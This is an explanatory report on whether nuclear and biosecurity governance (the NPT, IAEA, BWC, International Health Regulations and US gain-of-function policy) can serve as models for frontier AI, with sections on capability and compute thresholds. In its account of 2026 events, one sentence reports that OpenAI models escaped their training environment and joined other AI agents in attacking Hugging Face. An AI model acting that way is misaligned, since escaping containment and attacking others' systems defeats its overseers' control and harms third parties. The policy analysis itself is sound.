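# Nuclear and biosecurity governance as models for governing frontier AI: coordination between states, disclosure of capability thresholds, and defensive deployment before release

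## The proposal and its background

Frontier AI governance is the body of rules, agreements and company practices for managing the risks of the most capable AI models. Much of it concerns what should happen when a company tests a new model and finds that it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The questions then are whom the company must tell, who may use the model first, and what other countries get to know. Since 2023, governments, scientists and AI companies have looked for answers in the governance of nuclear technology and dangerous biology, where states have worked on similar questions for half a century or more.

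In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Critical is the highest rating on OpenAI's own danger scale, as Bilge (2026) noted in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that companies usually know of a serious risk long before governments or international organisations can respond. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, wrote to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies increasingly run their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of those models may never reach the market.

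Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those close behind them. These models can write prose, computer code and laboratory protocols, and many of their risky abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used both for protection and for serious harm. Finding software flaws is the standard example, because a bank's engineers can use a list of flaws to repair them and a criminal gang can use the same list to break in.

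How far a developer can control such an ability depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that produce its answers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, refuse requests and correct faults. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and strip out its built-in protections, and nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, an ability that one company restricts today will probably be available without restrictions within about a year. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

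Cyber and biological abilities dominate the debate, for somewhat different reasons. In cybersecurity the evidence is direct. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the AI Security Institute's hardest test, a simulated company network, in just over five hours without human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. The simulation had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the model's protections against misuse. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many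 real ones.

In biology the evidence is thinner and the worst case is larger. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that one OpenAI model of 2025 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In the same year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is much less clear whether this kind of knowledge makes an attack more likely. An attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Early experiments comparing people with and without AI assistance found little or no effect, but a later one found that the assistance helped substantially. Researchers can rarely test the question directly, since doing so might break national security law or an arms treaty, so they use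 harmless substitute tasks. Biology stays on the agenda because a single successful attack could start a pandemic that spreads across borders.

Both fields also have defences that work but take time. Engineers have to write software patches and get them installed, and health authorities need tests, drugs and vaccines. A few months' warning is therefore very useful in both.

### Four precedents

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to promote peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. It has 191 member states, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and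 they promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The other 186 promise not to make or acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks those 186 states through safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that show whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty, and neither are India, Israel and Pakistan. AI companies also use "safeguards" for protections built into a model, which this report calls "model safeguards".

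The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. They may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use biological and toxin weapons. The convention has no inspectorate and therefore no formal verification, meaning a check by an outside party that a declaration is true and a commitment is kept.

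The International Health Regulations (IHR) cover disease outbreaks and other health emergencies that may cross borders, whatever their origin. They are legally binding on 196 countries, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) page *International Health Regulations*. Each country must be able to detect and respond to such events and must notify the WHO of them. Governments must also verify reports that reach the WHO through unofficial sources.

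National oversight of dangerous pathogen research works at the level of the laboratory. In July 2026, the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) defines this as research that enhances a biological agent's properties in ways that make it more dangerous. The policy binds researchers and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*.

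The three international instruments bind states, and the American policy binds recipients of public money. None of them quite fits the usual case in AI, in which a private company discovers a danger in its own commercial product.

### Coordination, disclosure and defence

The AI proposals vary widely in ambition, but their elements serve three functions. Coordination between states means agreeing on what to restrict, check and share. Threshold disclosure means telling a designated body that a model has reached, or is about to reach, a capability threshold. This is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers a duty, such as reporting or restricted release. Because ability is hard to measure, some proposals instead use a compute threshold, a stated amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Defensive deployment means giving a capable model, or the protections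 built with it, to defenders before general release.

Each of these measures is weak without the others. A company might, for example, develop a model that can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals run on. Without an agreed threshold, the company has no point at which it must report this, and two companies with equally dangerous models may decide differently. If neither reports, the hospitals' software suppliers will not know that they have flaws to repair, or how long they have to repair them, until the day the model is released to everyone, including attackers.

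Reporting a danger to a government office does little good unless the office can get the model or its findings to the people who maintain the software. Any head start lasts only until a second developer releases a comparable model, perhaps in another country or with open weights. One country's rules therefore give defenders time only to the extent that the other countries with capable developers follow similar rules.

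Coordination also depends on early access. Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, describes how the US Department of Commerce cleared Anthropic's most capable model for roughly a hundred American institutions in mid-2026, two weeks after an export-control suspension had taken it offline for everyone. The White House made both decisions, and European officials publicly complained about depending on Washington. A government that receives neither the information nor the early access seems to have little reason to hold back its own developers for the sake of the arrangement.

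The older institutions cover these functions unevenly. The NPT and the BWC mainly coordinate states. The IHR's duty to notify most resembles threshold disclosure, although it covers events already under way, whereas an AI company would report a capability that perhaps nobody has misused yet. None of the four precedents is mainly designed to give defenders a head start. The IHR comes closest, because an early report gives other countries time to prepare before a disease reaches them.

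There is also no agreement on who should receive an AI company's report. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which emerging capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They reason that companies may notice a new ability first, but that people who know weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it creates a concrete risk. Such a forum would be a multi-stakeholder body, in which governments sit with companies, independent experts or civil society. Accascina would start with a small evaluation unit at the United Nations and invite the companies to extend to it the voluntary testing agreements they already have with the British and American governments.

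### From the 2023 proposal to the events of 2026

On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post on AI systems far more capable than any then in existence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) begins with coordination among the leading development efforts. Major governments could set up a joint project for many of those efforts to join, or the parties could agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year. The founders then propose "something like an IAEA" for any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. This international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy a system and how securely they must hold it. Tracking computing power and energy use would help to make the scheme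 workable. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow with rules of their own. The agency would confine itself to existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to national governments. (The post's remaining idea is technical: research into how to make a superintelligence safe at all.)

The post proposes coordination and a threshold. It includes no separate duty to report, presumably because inspectors would find out for themselves, and no provision for defenders. The founders set the threshold far beyond the systems of 2023, whose risks they judged comparable with those of other internet technologies, and they wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold. Three years later, OpenAI was applying its highest danger rating, at least provisionally, to a model it had already built.

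Quartz objected at the time that the IAEA was not an obviously reassuring example. North Korea had expelled IAEA inspectors and left the agency, whose director general had warned in 2019 that it was struggling to keep up with inspections.

Meanwhile, international work on AI moved towards shared science and voluntary commitments. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and commissioned the International AI Safety Report. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing risk as their models improved, typically by tying protective measures to predefined capability thresholds.

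On 7 April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing. Over the next two days more than 100 specialists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological risks. In July it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped their training environment and joined a large group of other AI agents in attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Common Dreams, *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of a "tipping point" and promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda when the UK takes over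 the presidency in 2027.

None of this has produced agreement on what to build. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, thinks pacing development would not reduce the danger of extinction, and argues for an international prohibition on superintelligence in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay for Foreign Affairs, sees very little hope of a binding treaty while China and the United States each believe they must outrun the other, and proposes an international standards body instead. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is too hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

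Accascina answers this pessimism with a historical precedent. In 1953 nuclear capability lay mostly with two hostile powers, and any shared arrangement looked politically impossible. Four years later the IAEA existed, because both sides preferred seeing each other's programmes to guessing at them. The parallel has some force against Trager's doubt, which is about rivalry, but less against Kozyulin's, because people can copy an AI model by downloading a file, which was never possible with an enrichment plant.

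## When an institution can be copied from one field to another

Accascina's appeal to 1953 and Kozyulin's doubts about an AI counterpart to the IAEA belong to the same dispute, over an argument from precedent. In full, the argument is:

1. The institution worked in its own field.
2. It worked because that field had certain features.
3. Frontier AI has those features too.
4. So a similar institution would work for frontier AI.

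Most of the public debate is about whether AI has the features that an institution copied from another field would need to work. The claims about the original field also need checking. If the institution did not succeed there, or if the success had other causes, its record is no reason to expect a copy to work for AI.

### Did the originals work, and why?

In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, RAND). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) examines how states checked compliance with three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest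 system of each kind had no known major failure, but some of the weaker systems before them did. Inspectors who focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb before governments tightened the rules. The systems that worked took decades of repair, and a new AI agency would presumably start out more like the early ones.

The biological record is more mixed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the BWC, which has no inspectors, failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors later exposed. Scientists' own restraint has one clear success and one clear failure. In the 1970s leading geneticists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories everywhere observed it, Vermeer reports, until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on rules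 for resuming the work. In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. The work breached Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about it but had not stopped it.

These results are hard to explain because there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it without Hiroshima or with cheap uranium. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the IAEA historian Röhrlich, disputes the usual explanation, which credits the shock of the 1945 bombings and a clear line between reactors and bombs. Röhrlich notes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought the weapons' spread could not be stopped, and that the first international authority took more than a decade to build. Most proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and states settled it by negotiation. If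 that is right, the institutions partly created some of the features that supposedly made them possible, and the lack of those features in AI today is weaker evidence than it seems that similar institutions can't be built there.

Chemical weapons control offers a second history to learn from, because the designers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) modelled it on the IAEA. The OPCW checks compliance with a 1997 treaty, and Wasil and colleagues report that it has 193 member states and sends inspectors to them. The chemical industry is large and mostly private, and its products have many peaceful uses, so inspection does not seem to require state ownership or a technology with few uses. But Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and an article in Lawfare argues that anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" must consider the difficulties both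 agencies have had. Chemicals also differ from model weights in that someone has to manufacture and store every tonne.

### Uses of the precedent that need little resemblance

Some people study nuclear history for lessons about AI without wanting to copy an institution. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons from the nuclear field. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, its history or its politics. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, contained no recommendations, or were limited to proposals for applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

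The 43 works address four problems. Some study the years after the discovery of fission in 1938 to learn how societies first dealt with a technology that might transform them. Others examine rivalry and strategy between states. A third group proposes international institutions and agreements, often modeled on the IAEA, and the rest draw on nuclear power regulation for ways to make AI safe domestically.

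Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is useful in several ways that do not require the two fields to be very similar. It supplies concepts. For example, one study in the review combined the theories of arms races and patent races, and concluded that spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The comparison also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And it widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. Statesmen once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so an equally drastic proposal for AI would not be unprecedented.

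These are real uses, though the selection rules probably make the analogy look more useful than it is, because a writer who thinks it worthless is unlikely to derive recommendations from it. A survey of how researchers use a comparison also cannot show that the lessons they draw are correct. And any proposal for AI inspectors or supply controls that rests on their success with uranium does depend on AI resembling uranium.

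### The "wrong framework" critique

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, and Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, denied the resemblance within weeks of OpenAI's post. Security scholars Horowitz and Kahn (2025) developed the critique most fully in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

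Nuclear technology and AI differ in how widely people use them. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity. A country can forgo the bomb and still have reactors, but forgoing AI would mean giving up something useful in almost every industry. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of an AI model increases with how good it is. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that a reactor can run without the steps that only a bomb requires, while the same AI system that helps chemists find a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

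Advocates usually reply by narrowing the scope of the rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would apply special scrutiny only above a compute threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time, so that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. This is a good answer for a duty to test or report, which deprives nobody of AI, but a poor one when the aim is to ban a harmful ability and keep its useful counterpart, because both are in the same model.

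*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method yet predicts what harm a model will do. A finished model is also a file, like encryption software, and Vermeer finds a discouraging precedent in American export controls on encryption. Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, American software firms probably lost business, and the deliberately weakened export versions left security holes that were still being discovered in 2023.

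Belfield and Baker answer that training a frontier model is a physical process that requires enormous numbers of specialised chips. The supply of those chips is more concentrated than its nuclear equivalent. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this will last, and cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024), who worked out the comparison between chips and uranium in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concede two further limits: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel. Belfield and Baker's argument therefore applies to training new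 frontier models, but not to the spread of finished ones.

Private ownership of AI models also complicates an agreement between states, but it does not rule one out. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero, whereas in the 1950s states held most of the risky nuclear technology and could bargain over it directly. But the OPCW deals with a private industry, and Klyman and Piliero recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model because it makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A harder problem is that a government cannot take responsibility for a danger it does not know about.

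The critics' strongest argument is that AI capabilities spread quickly. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology never developed like that, but Toner writes that an AI ability which once required a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also treats the speed of diffusion as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology.

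Institutions can start small and adapt, which is the usual reply to Toner's point. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board regularly assesses advances in chemistry, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes similar arrangements for AI. This is sensible advice, but it does not really answer Toner, because the IAEA had time to grow slowly while the material requirements for a bomb were not falling rapidly. The IAEA also opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and an AI agency that took as long to open would miss many generations of models.

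As for agreement on the danger, Vermeer wrote in 2024 that catastrophic scenarios for AI lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones, and that the public might never fear AI as it learned to fear nuclear technology from Hiroshima and Chernobyl. Belfield expected tests of new models to supply the missing evidence. Tests have largely done so in cybersecurity, as the AI Security Institute's results show, but the evidence in biology is still ambiguous. Leaders also agree more about the danger than they did. Much of the current dispute is about the remedy, such as whether to adopt Miotti's prohibition or Trager's standards body.

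Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, than build a nuclear-style regime. This is also an argument from precedent, with medicines and aircraft in place of uranium, so it needs the same checks. One is whether the precedent applies to a technology that may be able to copy itself, which neither uranium nor aircraft can do.

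### Six conditions compared

AI is like nuclear technology in some respects but not in others, and arguing over whether the two are alike overall obscures this. The table compares AI, nuclear technology and biology on six conditions that make governance easier.

| Condition | Nuclear technology | Biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countable physical object | Yes: enriched uranium and plutonium | Barely: organisms multiply, and a small sample is enough | Chips, yes; finished models, no |
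| Few producers | Yes: few states can enrich or reprocess on an industrial scale | No: much of the equipment is cheap and widespread | Yes at the frontier; many more soon afterwards |
| Detectable activity | Mostly: tests are easy to detect, hidden plants harder | Rarely: weapons work can look like ordinary research | Large training runs, probably; misuse of a copied model, rarely |
| Shared fear | Strong, though agreement took years | Strong about weapons and pandemics; weaker about particular research | Growing, with little agreement on the remedy |
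| Slow change | Yes, in what a bomb requires | No: editing tools have become more precise and powerful | No: the cost of a given ability falls quickly |
| An available defence | Very little against an explosion | Yes, but slow: tests, drugs and vaccines | Patches for software; for biological misuse, the same as in biology |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as having physical assets that governments can control, since the work involves cell cultures and patients. Governments can control access to a laboratory, but an inspector can't rule out theft by checking whether a flask of bacteria is missing, because a thief can take a drop and grow another flask.

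Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that biology is the closer parallel to AI. Causing harm with nuclear science takes a determined government and rare materials that international bodies monitor, whereas language models, like the tools of modern biology, are within reach of companies, laboratories and even individual researchers. The table mostly supports this view. The large exception is frontier AI, which looks closer to the nuclear case because training it takes vast data centres that few companies can afford.

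Biology resembles AI more closely than nuclear technology does, but the international regime against biological weapons is much weaker than the one against nuclear weapons. If the features of a field determine what kind of institution it can support, an international regime for AI might be as weak as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

How worrying this is depends on why the BWC is weak. Biology may be the cause, since inspectors have little to count and weapons research can pass for medicine. Politics also played a part. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verification because it might expose proprietary information. Chemical companies have trade secrets too, yet governments accepted inspections under the chemical treaty, which suggests that politics matters a good deal. But a stockpile of nerve agent is also easier to find than a culture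 of anthrax, so the comparison does not settle the question. Both problems apply to AI, because model weights are even easier to copy than microbes and AI companies guard their secrets closely.

Still, the weakness of the BWC is evidence about only one kind of institution, the treaty that bans a weapon and, in its nuclear form, sends inspectors to count the material used to make it. Biosecurity also relies on measures that don't require an inventory of every vial. States must report outbreaks, funders can review dangerous experiments before they begin, and health authorities prepare tests and vaccines. The BWC's weakness therefore seems to show that nuclear-style inspection transfers badly wherever the dangerous thing copies itself, but AI governance could still borrow from these other measures.

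The biosecurity models also have gaps. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to extend to AI the US framework for "dual use research of concern", which is research whose results someone could directly use to harm public health or national security. They admit that the framework works largely through government funding, which the main AI developers do not depend on, so a legislature would have to make the funding conditions a requirement for doing business.

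Vermeer would use elements of nuclear governance if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, and something closer to the governance of genetic engineering if it is dangerous and cheap to build. In 2026 both descriptions seem to fit the same AI ability at different times. While only a few companies with giant data centres have the ability, inspectors could inspect those data centres. Once it is available in an open-weight model, the remaining options are mostly reporting, preparation and repair. Nuclear-style controls can therefore work only during the ability's adaptation buffer, the period before it becomes widely available.

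## Capability thresholds

If nuclear-style controls can work only during an ability's adaptation buffer, someone has to notice when the buffer begins. A threshold specifies in advance what should trigger the controls. It consists of a measurable quantity, a level of that quantity, and a duty that applies once something reaches that level. For a drink-driving limit, these are blood alcohol, a stated concentration, and the duty not to drive.

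Proposals for AI define thresholds in terms of training compute, capability or risk. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. People ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Compute is the easiest to measure, but it is the weakest indicator of harm.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's risk threshold for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely is one in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD account of a discussion at the AI Action Summit, describes why a similar figure is hard to set for AI. There is little data on past incidents, the systems keep changing, and a general-purpose model can contribute to many kinds of harm. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. The comparison is fair on novelty,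 but a reactor has one job and a known set of parts, and engineers can study how each part fails. For now, the practical options for AI are thresholds based on compute or on capability.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The central nuclear threshold is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20% of the uranium. For uranium below 20%, which needs more processing before it is usable in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacture, so they are not the same as critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

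This threshold mainly sets a duty for inspectors. States must account for much smaller amounts, but the significant quantity determines what the IAEA must be able to detect. Its inspections at a facility should allow it to conclude that nobody has diverted 8 kg of plutonium, either all at once or gradually.

The agency also has to detect a diversion in time, so it estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other components. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, plutonium still inside used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly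 match these conversion times. Inspectors therefore have to check separated plutonium far more often than reactor fuel. The rule permits longer intervals in a state where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

These numbers are stable because they depend on physics. How readily a plutonium nucleus splits does not change with the year or the country. A skilled designer may need less material than a novice, but there is a limit to how much less. Any competent laboratory can weigh a sample and measure its isotopes.

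The 20% enrichment line, however, is a convention. Enrichment is a continuous scale that starts at about 0.7% in natural uranium, and nothing abrupt happens at 20%. The line works because laboratories can measure enrichment precisely and governments use the same figure.

### Lists and consequences in biology

A dangerous organism can multiply from a tiny sample, so biosecurity has no equivalent of measuring plutonium in kilograms. Regulators instead name dangerous agents or describe dangerous results. Between 2024 and 2026, the United States moved from a mixture of the two to a test based almost entirely on results.

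The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divided risky research into two categories. Research fell into Category 1 if it met three conditions:

1. It used a listed agent. The list included the pathogens that American law already controlled most tightly and most of those that need high-containment laboratories.
2. Experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment.
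3. Someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm with little or no further work.

Category 2 covered experiments likely to make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous or to bring back an extinct one, and it had no fixed list. In both categories, the researcher made the first assessment, a committee at their institution checked it, and the federal funding agency decided whether the benefits justified the risks. For Category 2, a panel convened by the government department also advised on the decision.

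This system hardly had a chance to operate. It took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after an executive order on the same subject, according to the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. The order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.

The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which drops the list and applies to any biological agent. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that stops a health system from working properly. The seven outcomes largely resemble those in the 2024 policy. A single new federal body must review work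 that only *might* lead to such an outcome, normally within 90 days. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including developing software that designs organisms, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

The new body is independent of the agency that wants to fund a project but not of the government, since the funding agencies set it up and federal officials sit on it alongside outside specialists. It sees only the projects that others send it. Researchers still make the first judgement and must state in writing whether a project falls under the policy. Each year, reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered, and a researcher or institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for a false one.

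The case for testing consequences is that lists go out of date. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas because no list can cover everything that biology might produce. A test of consequences covers mirror organisms, for example, which a list of known pathogens would miss. These would be microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and some scientists fear that they could threaten all other life. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026), who directs the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, adds that the policy contains the first explicit federal ban on such research.

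Many scientists object that they cannot tell what the 2026 policy covers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls on this kind of research, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the guidance it replaced (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024). *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports his view that the 2026 policy's implementation could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Because Lipsitch favors regulation, his uncertainty is strong evidence that the vagueness is a real problem and not just a complaint from people who dislike oversight. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall told Reardon that the aim was to put a chill on infectious disease research generally.

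Others dispute the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and that the society's strategy chief would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. An infection-prevention consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

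Tuberculosis research shows the effect of the change. The 2024 list of agents expressly left out the bacterium that causes the disease. Yet about half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), although the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The pause followed the executive order, whose wording the 2026 policy largely repeats. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that work already suspended must stay suspended until the agencies finish their guidance and set up the review.

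The same shift is under way in the sale of custom DNA. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes an American standard under which suppliers are expected, from 13 October 2026, to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

A test based on consequences covers more than a list does, but it moves the hard decisions from the people who write the rule to the people who apply it. Without guidance and a working review body, researchers have to guess. An AI threshold based on consequences would have the same weakness, and the people applying it would have to assess models that change much faster than research grants do.

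### Counting operations

The first thresholds in AI law were based on training compute, which is easy to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this compute before training starts, and an outsider can compare it with the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity they use.

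It takes a large data centre to reach the Californian line. Suppose that a chip performs an effective 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, which allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data. Then:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5×10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 chips running for 90 days

The same calculation gives about 3,200 chips at the European threshold. Few organisations could assemble the larger number unnoticed, but many more could assemble 3,200.

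Better algorithms weaken both compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* years, a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h) after *t* years, falling to 10²⁵ after about 3.3*h* years. With a halving time of one year, chosen only for illustration, a developer could match today's 32,000-chip model with 3,200 chips in a little over three years. The new model would be as dangerous as the old one but far below California's threshold. More carefully selected training data has a similar effect.

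Belfield proposes raising the threshold over time, which solves a different problem. As chips get cheaper and training runs get bigger, a fixed threshold gradually takes in companies that are no longer at the frontier. A rising threshold keeps the rules focused on the largest developers. But a particular dangerous ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, and only a falling threshold would continue to catch it, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

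*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked 166 experts in late 2024 to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 to +2. They disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (+0.79). This gap is hard to interpret because companies know the technical weaknesses of the measure best but would also face the scrutiny. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

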